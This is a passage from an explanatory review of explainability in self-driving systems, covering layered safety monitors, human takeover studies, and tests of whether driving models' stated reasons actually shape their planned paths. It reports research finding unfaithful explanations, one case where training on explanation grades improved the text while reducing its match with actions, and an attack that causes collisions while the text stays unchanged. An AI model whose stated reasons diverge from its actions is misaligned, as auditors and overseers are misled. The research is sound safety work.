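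In the experiments in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), however, CEMA explained the decisions of IGP2, a readable planner. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest using IGP2 as a surrogate for a neural planner. The explanations would then be faithful only when the two planners decide for the same reasons, and a passenger couldn't tell when they don't.

In the other version, the modules themselves are meant to be readable. Perception uses a concept bottleneck, the planner searches through named manoeuvres as IGP2 does, and control projects a network's output onto a safe set. The perception and control modules still contain neural networks, so they are readable mainly at the points where engineers can inspect or restrict them. Readable functions could also serve as a fallback when a monitor detects that a black box is behaving unexpectedly.

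Kuznietsov and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an error gets through only if the holes line up. They write that the monitoring system could serve as a tool for "comprehensive safety guarantees". That depends on whether the layers fail independently.

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their failures are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 errors happen in the dark, and that each layer misses 50 of those and 50 of the 900 that happen in daylight. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall. But even if their failures are independent within each condition, about 25 errors in the dark and 3 in daylight get past both layers. That is 2.8 per cent of all errors, nearly three times the original 1 per cent. If the second layer always failed when the first did, it would catch none of the errors the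 first missed.

Some of SafeX's layers are connected in this way. If the detector misses the pedestrian at dusk, Keser's monitor has no box to examine. The decision tree receives an object list without the pedestrian and lets the car drive on, and the projection in the controller keeps a safe distance only from objects on that list. An engineer might notice an odd heat map the next day, but the heat map would not make the car brake. The missed detection passes through the whole stack, and more checks that use the same list would not help.

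The layers work better against other kinds of error. If perception lists the pedestrian correctly but the neural planner accelerates anyway, a decision tree using the same list has a good chance of flagging the mistake, because its faults are likely to differ from the planner's. This is less certain if engineers trained the tree to imitate that planner. For missed objects, the most useful extra layer probably uses a separate source of information, such as radar or laser measurements that do not pass through the camera network. Kuznietsov and colleagues call for "independent" layers, and engineers have to measure that independence by running all the layers on the same difficult scenes and counting how often they fail together.

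Kuznietsov and colleagues describe SafeX as conceptual and report no test of the assembled system. The experiments on its parts used different data and different detectors or planners, so their results can't be combined to estimate how often the whole system would fail. The 2026 studies of shields and concept bottlenecks each examine a single part and don't provide that estimate either.

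## Explanations for passengers, drivers and remote operators

A person looking through the windscreen can see the road without relying on the car's perception network. People are therefore a promising extra check for pedestrians the network misses, provided they know when to step in. Atakishiyev and colleagues want live explanations to show them when, so that anyone on board who notices a mistake can press an emergency stop button. They call this use "explain to control".

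How useful a message is depends on who receives it. A Level 3 driver has seconds to take over, a Level 4 passenger has at most a stop button, and a remote operator is advising a stopped vehicle.

### Time to read, judge and act

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations by how quickly people need them. The last column of this table is an estimate of who could realistically act on each kind.

| Time scale | Example | Who could act on it |
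|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Why the car has just braked for a sudden obstacle | Nobody on board |
| Seconds | The car has detected a pedestrian, or needs help at a blind corner | An alert driver |
| Seconds to minutes | Why the car is about to change its route | A driver, passenger or remote operator |
| Minutes to years after the trip | What the car decided at each point, and why | Engineers and investigators |

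A car may be able to produce a message in milliseconds, but people need much longer to use one. Take a car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) that displays "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", the message proposed for the car that misread a taped sign. With rough but fairly generous assumptions, the time budget looks like this:

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message and look at it | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
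| Read seven words at four words a second | 1.75 s | 44 m |
| Compare the message with the road and decide it is wrong | 1 s | 25 m |
| Reach the brake or stop button | 0.75 s | 19 m |
| Total | 4 s | 100 m |

Braking to a halt at 7 metres per second squared takes another 45 metres. This may be good enough for a misread speed limit, because the danger builds up gradually as the car gains speed. But if a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, the car reaches them in 2.4 seconds, when the person on board has barely finished reading the explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe "reactive critical" scenes, such as an oncoming car appearing at close range, that leave too little time to react. In such scenes the car has to brake by itself, though an explanation may reassure the passengers afterwards.

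According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), drivers in one study preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted, not afterwards. A car that announces a lane change several seconds ahead gives a person a chance to object. However, the car can announce only what it has detected. If it misses a pedestrian, it will give no message about them, and the person on board would have to notice the omission.

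People also have to keep paying attention to the explanations. A car that gives an explanation every 20 seconds gives 180 an hour. If a dangerous mistake shows up in one explanation per 1,000 hours of driving, that is one in 180,000, and few people would still be checking by then.

### What drivers did in simulators

A Level 3 car requests help, so the driver doesn't need to check every message. Atakishiyev and colleagues support their case for well-timed explanations with an experiment from Huang and Pitts's *Takeover requests for automated driving* (2021). Twenty-four students rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 mph (about 27 metres a second) while playing a spot-the-difference game. Sometimes roadworks blocked the lane ahead, and the car requested a takeover either 4 or 7 seconds before reaching them. The students had to move into whichever neighbouring lane had more room.

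| | 4 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the steering wheel or accelerator | 1.75 s | 1.79 s |
| Lane change under way | 2.90 s | 2.91 s |
| Peak acceleration | 11.23 m/s² | 10.67 m/s² |

The shorter warning led to reactions that were only 0.04 seconds faster and driving that was about 5 per cent rougher, though both differences were statistically significant. The 2.9 seconds is more striking, because by then the car had covered about 78 of the 107 metres that a 4-second warning allows. The conditions were also favourable, since the participants were in their twenties, had practised, and faced a takeover about every two minutes.

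The signals were yellow dots, beeps and vibrations, so the experiment supports giving people enough warning but did not test explanations. Vibration mattered more than the length of the warning. Drivers took 1.71 seconds to respond to vibration alone and 2.00 seconds to a beep alone. A vibrating belt gives no reason for the takeover, so this is evidence that vibration is a good alarm. *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* (2021) describes another simulator study with 24 people, in which a 3-second warning produced the fastest reactions but a high perceived workload.

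Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested spoken explanations using a simulated Level 3 car and 39 drivers aged 19 to 30. The messages varied while the participants were driving the car themselves, covering the hazard ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), what would happen next ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), or both. Every driver tried all three versions.

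Drivers who heard the full message began to steer 6.15 seconds after the voice started, compared with 4.67 seconds when they heard only what would happen next. At 25 metres a second, a car travels 37 metres in that extra time. The longer message may explain the whole delay, because six words take about two seconds to say. How soon drivers braked did not differ significantly, and nobody crashed. Yet 21 of the 39 drivers ranked the full message first, and only 4 preferred the version that led to the fastest steering. Asking people which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them react.

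An older experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), found a similar conflict. In a simulator, 64 students drove a car with automatic emergency braking, which responded to obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking" (how), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (why), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

In a study by Koo and colleagues, students who heard only how the car was acting ("Car is braking") drifted over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. The researchers suggest that this message made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Students who heard both how and why drifted least often, 1.06 times, but they also felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Drivers liked the message that gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") best.

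This is some of the better evidence that the wording of an explanation can change how people drive, but it is thin. The team measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. If the messages had no effect, six independent measures would still produce at least one result at the 1 per cent level about 6 per cent of the time. Later papers cite the study as evidence that explanations can overload drivers, but Koo and colleagues inferred overload from reported feelings rather than measuring it.

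The study also doesn't test the central claim. The car braked for real obstacles, so the students never had to use an explanation to catch a mistake. The warnings were also true in the experiments by Huang and Pitts and Wang. A proper test of "explain to control" would have to include dangerous errors by the car and count both needless interventions and prevented crashes.

### What passengers felt

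Most research on passengers measures trust and perceived safety, which companies have good reason to care about. Neither shows that a ride is safer.

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations on real roads, using mixed-reality displays. The windscreen display showed passengers what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either all the time or only in risky moments. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's behaviour. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the team also tested the displays in a laboratory, and they cite the work as support for adapting explanations to risk.

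A display like this could in principle reveal a missed pedestrian, because a passenger would see a person on the road with no marking around them. Showing it only in risky moments weakens that benefit. If the car estimates risk from its own list of detected objects, a missed pedestrian won't raise the estimate, and the display may stay off when a passenger could have spotted the error.

The reasons given may matter more for understanding. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports a study in which 101 people received different types of explanation for driving events. One group was told why the car acted, another why it did not do something else, a third what would have happened if the scene had been different, and a fourth only what the car did. The "why not" group did best in a quiz on every kind of event except near misses, according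 to *2.8 Explainability* (Omeiza and Kunze). It was also the only group whose positive comments about trust increased. The type of explanation made the most difference in collisions and emergencies. These results are encouraging for teaching people how a car behaves, though stopping a car in time is much harder than answering a quiz.

More detail can also make passengers uneasy. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, gave 39 people virtual-reality rides in a simulated Level 4 car. Vague spoken explanations hid all the perception system's errors, while specific ones exposed them, including harmless errors such as calling a van a bus. Anxiety rose when specific explanations revealed errors. However, vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones with very few errors. Participants could not take control, so the study measured their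 wish to intervene, not whether intervening would have helped.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied wrong explanations on a larger scale in *What Did My Car Say?*. They showed 232 people, mostly young adults, simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also got the action wrong, saying the car was merging right.

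| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People lost confidence in the driving when the car's messages were wrong, even though the driving had not changed. This reaction is partly sensible, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a worse mistake later. But the car in the videos always drove correctly and legally, so anyone who took over because of a wrong message would have interrupted good driving and risked a rear-end crash.

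Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation could alert passengers and lead them to pause the trip. Results from Kaufman and colleagues support the idea that wrong explanations alert people, since participants clearly noticed the errors and became less willing to rely on the car. The results also show a drawback, because most of the stops will be unnecessary if the text generator makes many more mistakes than the driving system.

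### Trust in a false message

The participants in that experiment had been asked to watch the road, and the errors were easy to see. A more dangerous case is a car that runs a red light and displays "The light has turned green". A passenger watching the junction can recognise the mistake, but the message may reassure one who has just looked up from a phone.

Research outside driving raises concerns about overtrust. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Omeiza and colleagues cite evidence that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. In driving research, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* reports signs of overtrust in an online study of 216 people who judged visualisations of a real ride. Experts interviewed by Wang also listed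 overtrust as a leading risk. They expected drivers to rely on the system more, look at their phones more and gradually lose skill. Some worried that manufacturers would treat explanations as a "get out of jail free card" after a crash, arguing that the driver had been informed.

Higher trust can cancel out the benefit of a useful explanation. Imagine a driver who supervises a Level 2 car and is watching the road for 80 per cent of its dangerous errors, and assume that watching is enough to prevent a crash. Fluent explanations make the driver more relaxed, so the figure drops to 60 per cent. If a message alerts the driver in time to a fraction x of the remaining errors, the share of errors caught is

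0.6 + 0.4x

In this invented example, if the messages reveal 10 per cent of the errors that the driver would otherwise miss, the driver catches 64 per cent of all errors, compared with 80 per cent without explanations. The messages would have to reveal half of those otherwise missed errors to bring the driver back to 80 per cent. A study that reports only higher trust therefore cannot establish whether people are safer. More trust is good if people were needlessly interrupting a competent car, but it is harmful if they stop watching a car that still needs supervision.

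A better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the car is performing. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations raised drivers' trust and also helped them understand an unexpected situation and assess the car's behaviour accurately. *When2Talk* (2026), in a review of earlier work, adds that telling people how uncertain the system is can help them judge what it can do. This only works if the uncertainty estimate is sound, because a car that misreads a traffic light with high confidence will display that confidence along with the wrong colour.

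### Advising a vehicle that has stopped

Remote operators are in some ways the best audience for a live explanation, because the car is standing still while they read it. A car moving at 25 metres a second would travel 100 metres during four seconds of reading. The operator can look through the cameras, ask for more information and take perhaps half a minute to decide. Operators are still under some pressure, particularly if the vehicle has stopped on a level crossing or in a motorway lane.

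In SAE's example of the empty bag, a useful message to a remote operator would include what stopped the car, how the car has classified the object, how certain it is and which sensors detected it. Details that may upset a passenger are valuable to an operator. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that knowing about perception errors could help operators recognise when to take control remotely. Omeiza and Kunze describe a related system in which the car continuously sends its position error to an operations centre. When the error exceeds a set limit, an alarm prompts action, such as parking safely. An explanation would mainly help staff decide what to do next.

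Remote operators see the scene only through the vehicle's sensors, while people on board can also look for themselves. If a child is hidden from the cameras behind a bag, the operator cannot see the child either. A confident label could also lead the operator to approve a request without checking the images. If vehicles ask to drive over 1,000 objects labelled "empty bag" and ten are solid, an operator who trusts the label approves all ten. An operator who examines the images first might catch eight, but would take a few more seconds per request.

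This suggests showing operators the images before the car's label, so that they form their own view. A company could test this fairly easily by replaying recorded stops, inserting some false labels, and counting wrong approvals and needless refusals with and without explanations. The experiments by Koo, Huang, Kim, Kaufman, Wang and Omeiza all tested drivers or passengers, so they provide the least evidence about remote operators, who have the most time to use an explanation.

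## Driving models that state their own reasons

A message can help a driver or a remote operator only if it is connected to what the car is acting on. When a separate program writes the message, as Video-LLaVA did for the six driving clips, there may be no connection. The connection could be closer in a driving vision-language-action model, a single system that takes in the camera images, writes a sentence about what it will do and why, and then plans the path. Because the sentence comes before the path, it could influence which path the model chooses. In 2026, several research groups tested whether it does.

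### From images to a sentence to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes in detail a driving model of the same name from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model cuts each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units a language model works with. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model also adds tokens for the car's recent motion. A language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes a short explanation one token at a time, basing each token on all those before it. In the dusk scene, it might write "Stop to yield to the pedestrian ahead".

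The path comes last, as 64 points spread over the next 6.4 seconds. A smaller network starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a drivable path. During these steps, it has access to Cosmos-Reason's internal numbers for the images, the car's motion and the explanation.

Generating the explanation takes most of the computing time. In NVIDIA's test, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 for a 40-token explanation. A version that planned a path without writing anything took 29 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 80 centimetres in 70 milliseconds, so the delay is a small but real drawback if the explanation doesn't improve the driving.

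Other models connect the text to the path differently. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then continues the sequence with special tokens that stand for small movements. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, and its planner then receives a "planning token", a list of numbers from the language model, instead of the words. In OmniDrive, the planner does not use the written reasoning at all.

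AutoVLA, Alpamayo and ORION all let the text influence the path, but none of them forces the path to depend on it. If o stands for the images and the car's motion, z for the text and a for the path, the probability of a particular text and path is

p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

The last term still contains o, so the planner receives both the text and the scene information. Ordinary training rewards it for good paths regardless of how much it relies on each.

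Removing o from that term would make every decision depend only on the text, but the car would drive badly because text such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian ahead" leaves out how far away the pedestrian is and where the lane bends. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine the decision, such as stopping or turning left, and that the images supply the details.

### Where the reasons come from

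Developers have trained models on written reasons since at least 2018, when Kim and colleagues published BDD-X, a collection of human-written explanations for driving videos. In 2023 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving without controlling the car. NVIDIA announced the Alpamayo family in January 2026, and by August it included Alpamayo 1.5 and the larger Alpamayo 2 Super.

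For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments called Chain of Causation. The labeller picks a moment just before the driver changed course or speed, notes what was visible in the previous two seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking the two. NVIDIA found that some explanations in older datasets cited events the driver could not yet have seen or included padding such as "sunny weather", and this procedure prevents both. Models such as GPT-5 write most of the labels, and people supply or check roughly a tenth.

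This probably improves the labels, but they record what an observer thinks in the scene caused a human driver's decision. As with the earlier text generators trained on human explanations, the model may have chosen its own path for a different reason.

NVIDIA promises more than this. Its *LLM Info* (2026) describes the text as a causal explanation of why the model chose a manoeuvre, "making driving decisions inspectable and auditable for safety validation". NVIDIA (2026) also promised "the interpretability needed for safety validation and regulatory collaboration" when it launched Alpamayo 2 Super. These are claims about faithfulness, because reading the stated reason lets an auditor check a decision only if the decision depended on that reason.

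NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark can't support these claims. In NVIDIA's results, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes the related public challenge as one for models that can reason about unusual scenes in natural language, which a model could do well without planning a path.

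There is better evidence that writing reasons improves driving. In difficult recorded scenes, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 had about 12 per cent less path error than a version trained to output only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. (*LLM Info* attributes the resulting 35 per cent reduction to close encounters, but in the original results it belongs to leaving the road.)

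In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful. Writing a sentence gives the model extra computation before it plans, and training on explanations may help it detect relevant objects. Either could improve the planned path even if the meaning of the sentence had no effect on it.

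NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based "teachers" that developers use to train smaller models for vehicles, so a smaller model's stated reasons would need their own tests. NVIDIA also suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super's paths and reasoning to evaluate the smaller models' output. That could help engineers find odd driving, but the reasons would be the teacher's rather than those of the model in the car.

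### Changing the text and measuring the path

The most direct test is to change the text, keep the images the same and see where the car goes. Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this with four models. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, and ran each test with three random seeds.

The researchers changed each model's own reasoning in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with an equally long string of full stops, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also negated the decision with a fixed template, so that "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path was clear and the car should proceed. In the fifth version, a language model rewrote the decision, for example changing "Nudge right" to "Nudge left".

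A path can shift a little whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the resulting shift:

effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For comparison, they also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres.

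| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Full stops | Other scene's decision | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
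| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends on having some reasoning text, but depends little on what the text means. On DriveLM, deleting the reasoning moved the path 45 centimetres more than a paraphrase did, while inserting a decision from another scene moved it about one centimetre more than a paraphrase. ORION is similar, in that rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

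Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text made almost no difference, presumably because the planner could get what it needed from the images and the car's motion. But false text did pull the path away. The largest effect, from rewriting the decision, was

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.195

or about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

That figure doesn't measure the text's share of the decision, because blanking the cameras is an extreme change that may not have appeared in training, and the resulting path may not be sensible. A better comparison would be with how far the path would have moved if the model had followed the new text. In the dusk scene, a car that drives on at 40 km/h instead of stopping within 9 metres ends up about 60 metres further along after 6.4 seconds. On average, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of the path only 2.1 metres more than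 paraphrasing it did. But if the new text called for a small sideways nudge, a 2-metre shift would mean the model had followed it fully. The published averages combine changes of speed with changes of direction, so they don't show how often the model followed the text.

A weak response to edited text can also be good driving. The edited text usually contradicts the camera images, and a car that drove at a visible pedestrian because its text described a clear road would be dangerous. Developers therefore have good reason to give the images priority over the text, but if they do, an auditor cannot assume that the stated reason determined the decision.

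### Stated directions and erased objects

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with the path that followed it. For every scene in which a model's text included a plan to move left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
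| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For the two Alpamayo models, the text predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would have. The test may be too harsh on them, though. Both examples of Alpamayo-1.5's sideways decisions in the study are nudges around an obstacle. If the road bends right, a car can nudge left around a parked van, as stated, and still end up to the right of where it started. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would be fairer.

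AutoVLA's high score should be read cautiously for a different reason. Its text and path nearly always agree, but that is poor evidence that the text controls the path. Inserting another scene's decision into the text barely changes the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn without the word influencing the turn.

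In another test, the team used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 cases with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, then ran the models again. The new text never treated the erased object as still present. This is a good result for the text, but a model that only processes the video could achieve it too.

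The path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often these mismatches occurred.

### One sentence, many paths

An explanation that agrees with the planned path may still leave out most of what matters. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo's explanations for 1,181 clips to a separate language model and had it predict from the text alone whether the planned path would come to a stop. It was right 84.3 per cent of the time. Always predicting "no stop" would have been right 75.5 per cent of the time, because only 24.5 per cent of the paths stopped. The text does carry some information,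 since the planned path stopped 64 per cent of the time when the language model predicted a stop, compared with 6 per cent when it predicted no stop.

The 1,181 clips had only 258 different explanations. For 36.9 per cent of the clips, the same explanation also appeared with a clip that had the opposite outcome, so that one car stopped and the other did not. The most common explanation, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared with 245 clips. In those clips, the distance the car planned to travel in 6.4 seconds ranged from 10 metres, a crawl, to 208 metres, an average of nearly 120 km/h. An auditor who read this explanation in a log would not know whether the car had left enough room.

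Feng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can alter the images so that the planned path leads to a collision while the text stays identical. They conclude that a safety monitor has to check the path itself.

### Text as a warning in fog

Text can still be a useful warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded the camera images for 1,996 driving scenes with noise, darkness, glare or fog, and compared Alpamayo-R1's output with its output for the clean images. At least one word of the explanation changed in 34 per cent of the 15,968 comparisons. One explanation changed from keeping distance to the vehicle ahead to keeping lane because nothing needed attention.

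The path moved about five times as far when the text changed, by an average of 21.8 metres compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at 64 points along the path. Dividing by the square root of 64 gives a typical gap at each point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed, which is most of a lane's width, and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

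Priyadershi and Frtunikj then counted any change in the text as an alarm, and any path change above 5 metres on their measure as unsafe. That threshold corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.6 metres between the two paths, so many of the "unsafe" paths may have been safe.

| Image condition | Large path changes caught | False alarms among the other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 79% | 4% |
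| Light fog | 77% | 4% |
| Darkness | 64% | 13% |
| Heavy fog | 60% | 10% |
| Severe noise | 63% | 27% |

The alarm worked best when the images were only slightly degraded, which is when it was least needed. In severe noise, the model often kept writing fluent explanations after the path had changed. Its statements that the lane ahead was clear were also equally confident whether the images were clean or badly degraded.

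The alarms are also a weak indicator of whether the new path was worse. In darkness, 39 per cent of the explanations changed, but the average error compared with the human driver's path rose by only 5 centimetres. Even in severe noise, it rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The explanations changed when the model's plan changed, and many of the new plans were about as good as the originals.

More than 80 per cent of the alarms in darkness were correct, but about half of the dark scenes involved a large path change. If only one scene in 100 did, about one alarm in 21 would be correct. A car on the road also has no clean version of a foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their monitor can't be used as tested, and suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next or training a small classifier to detect problems from the text.

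### How an unfaithful sentence can still give a warning

The results from KAIST and *Lost in Fog* are compatible if the text and the path both depend on the same internal numbers. The text could then warn of a bad path, even though correcting the text wouldn't improve the path.

An invented example with one internal number shows how this could work. Suppose s measures how strongly a network has detected the pedestrian at dusk, from 0 to 1. The network outputs "Stop for the pedestrian" if s is above 0.5 and "Keep lane, the road is clear" otherwise. The planner does not use the sentence and brakes at 6 × s metres per second squared.

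| s | Text | Stopping distance from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Stop for the pedestrian | 11 m |
| 0.55 | Stop for the pedestrian | 19 m |
| 0.30 | Keep lane, the road is clear | 34 m |

The pedestrian is 25 metres away. If fog lowers s from 0.95 to 0.30, the text changes and the car no longer stops in time, so the new text is a real warning. If s falls only to 0.55, the stopping distance grows by 8 metres, but the text doesn't show it. Feng and colleagues similarly found identical sentences paired with very different paths. If an engineer edits the sentence but not s, the braking doesn't change, much as AutoVLA's path hardly moved when its stated decision came from another scene.

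Alpamayo-1.5 fits this pattern less well, because false text did shift its path somewhat. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link they found as a correlation, and note that the text and the path may come from the same earlier processing without either controlling the other.

The difference matters most when engineers want to repair a fault. A change in the text is a good reason to inspect a scene, but training the model to write better sentences about pedestrians might improve the sentences without changing how the model brakes.

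### Training text and path to agree

NVIDIA ran into this problem while training a small version of Alpamayo-R1. The developers used reinforcement learning with up to three kinds of reward. A large language model graded the explanation against a reference. A set of rules checked whether the stated behaviour matched the path, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The third reward scored the path itself, penalising collisions and jerky driving.

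| Training | Explanation grade (0–5) | Text and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanation only | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation made the text much better but made it agree less with the path. A company that graded only the text would have seen just a large improvement. The developer's own results strongly support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility.

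Adding the reward for agreement fixed the mismatch, at least as measured by NVIDIA's rules. But training can increase that reward by changing the path to fit the text or by changing the text to fit the path. If only the text changes, it describes the path more accurately, which is useful, but it still has no influence on the path.

The KAIST results hint that reinforcement learning can also make the path depend more on the text. Alpamayo-1.5 had this training and the version of Alpamayo-R1 in the study did not, and negating the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about six times as far. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this training, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, as the basis for Alpamayo-1.5, so the training may not fully explain the difference.

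Foutter and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affects Alpamayo's reasoning. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the model's explanations from before and after training. The model's paths often improved even when its explanations stayed the same or got worse.

The team then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in a model's reasoning: whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the action follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the action and the justification. The team used Pinocchio's scores as a reward to train a separate driving model, which it tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

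| Training | All five links consistent | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward from a general language-model judge | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's advantage over the general judge is fairly small, and the comparison may favour Pinocchio because Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels used to train it and judged the final results. Even after this training, nearly two in five explanations failed at least one check.

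Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most with rare dangers, so they added hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced a path that suited the hazard in 32 per cent of scenes, compared with 15 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. Its text and path both dealt with the hazard in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes it amounts to about five successes against three.

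Developers can also enforce agreement between a model's text and its actions while the car drives. Foutter and colleagues mention earlier work that discards planned actions if they don't match the text. This lets the text affect the driving, but mistakes in the text can then affect it too. If a model outputs "the road is clear" while its planner is correctly braking for a pedestrian, a strict filter would discard the braking.

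Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five of Pinocchio's checks and still choose its path without relying on the text. Repeating the KAIST edits on a model trained with Pinocchio would help to show whether this happens. If negating "Stop for the pedestrian" still barely changed the path, the training would have produced better descriptions of the model's decisions without making those decisions depend on the stated reasons.

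## Explanations after a crash

Crash investigators can spend months on a driving system's records, so an explanation at this stage doesn't have to be quick, but it does have to be faithful. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue for this use of explanations with the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly while she is crossing a road alone, and nobody sees it. The question is what should happen next.

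The Molly problem came from the company ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich, and grew out of a working group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents it as an alternative to the trolley problem, which concerns whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. The Molly problem is closer to what a crash investigator needs to know, because it is about what the car does and records after a collision.

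### What people expect a car to record

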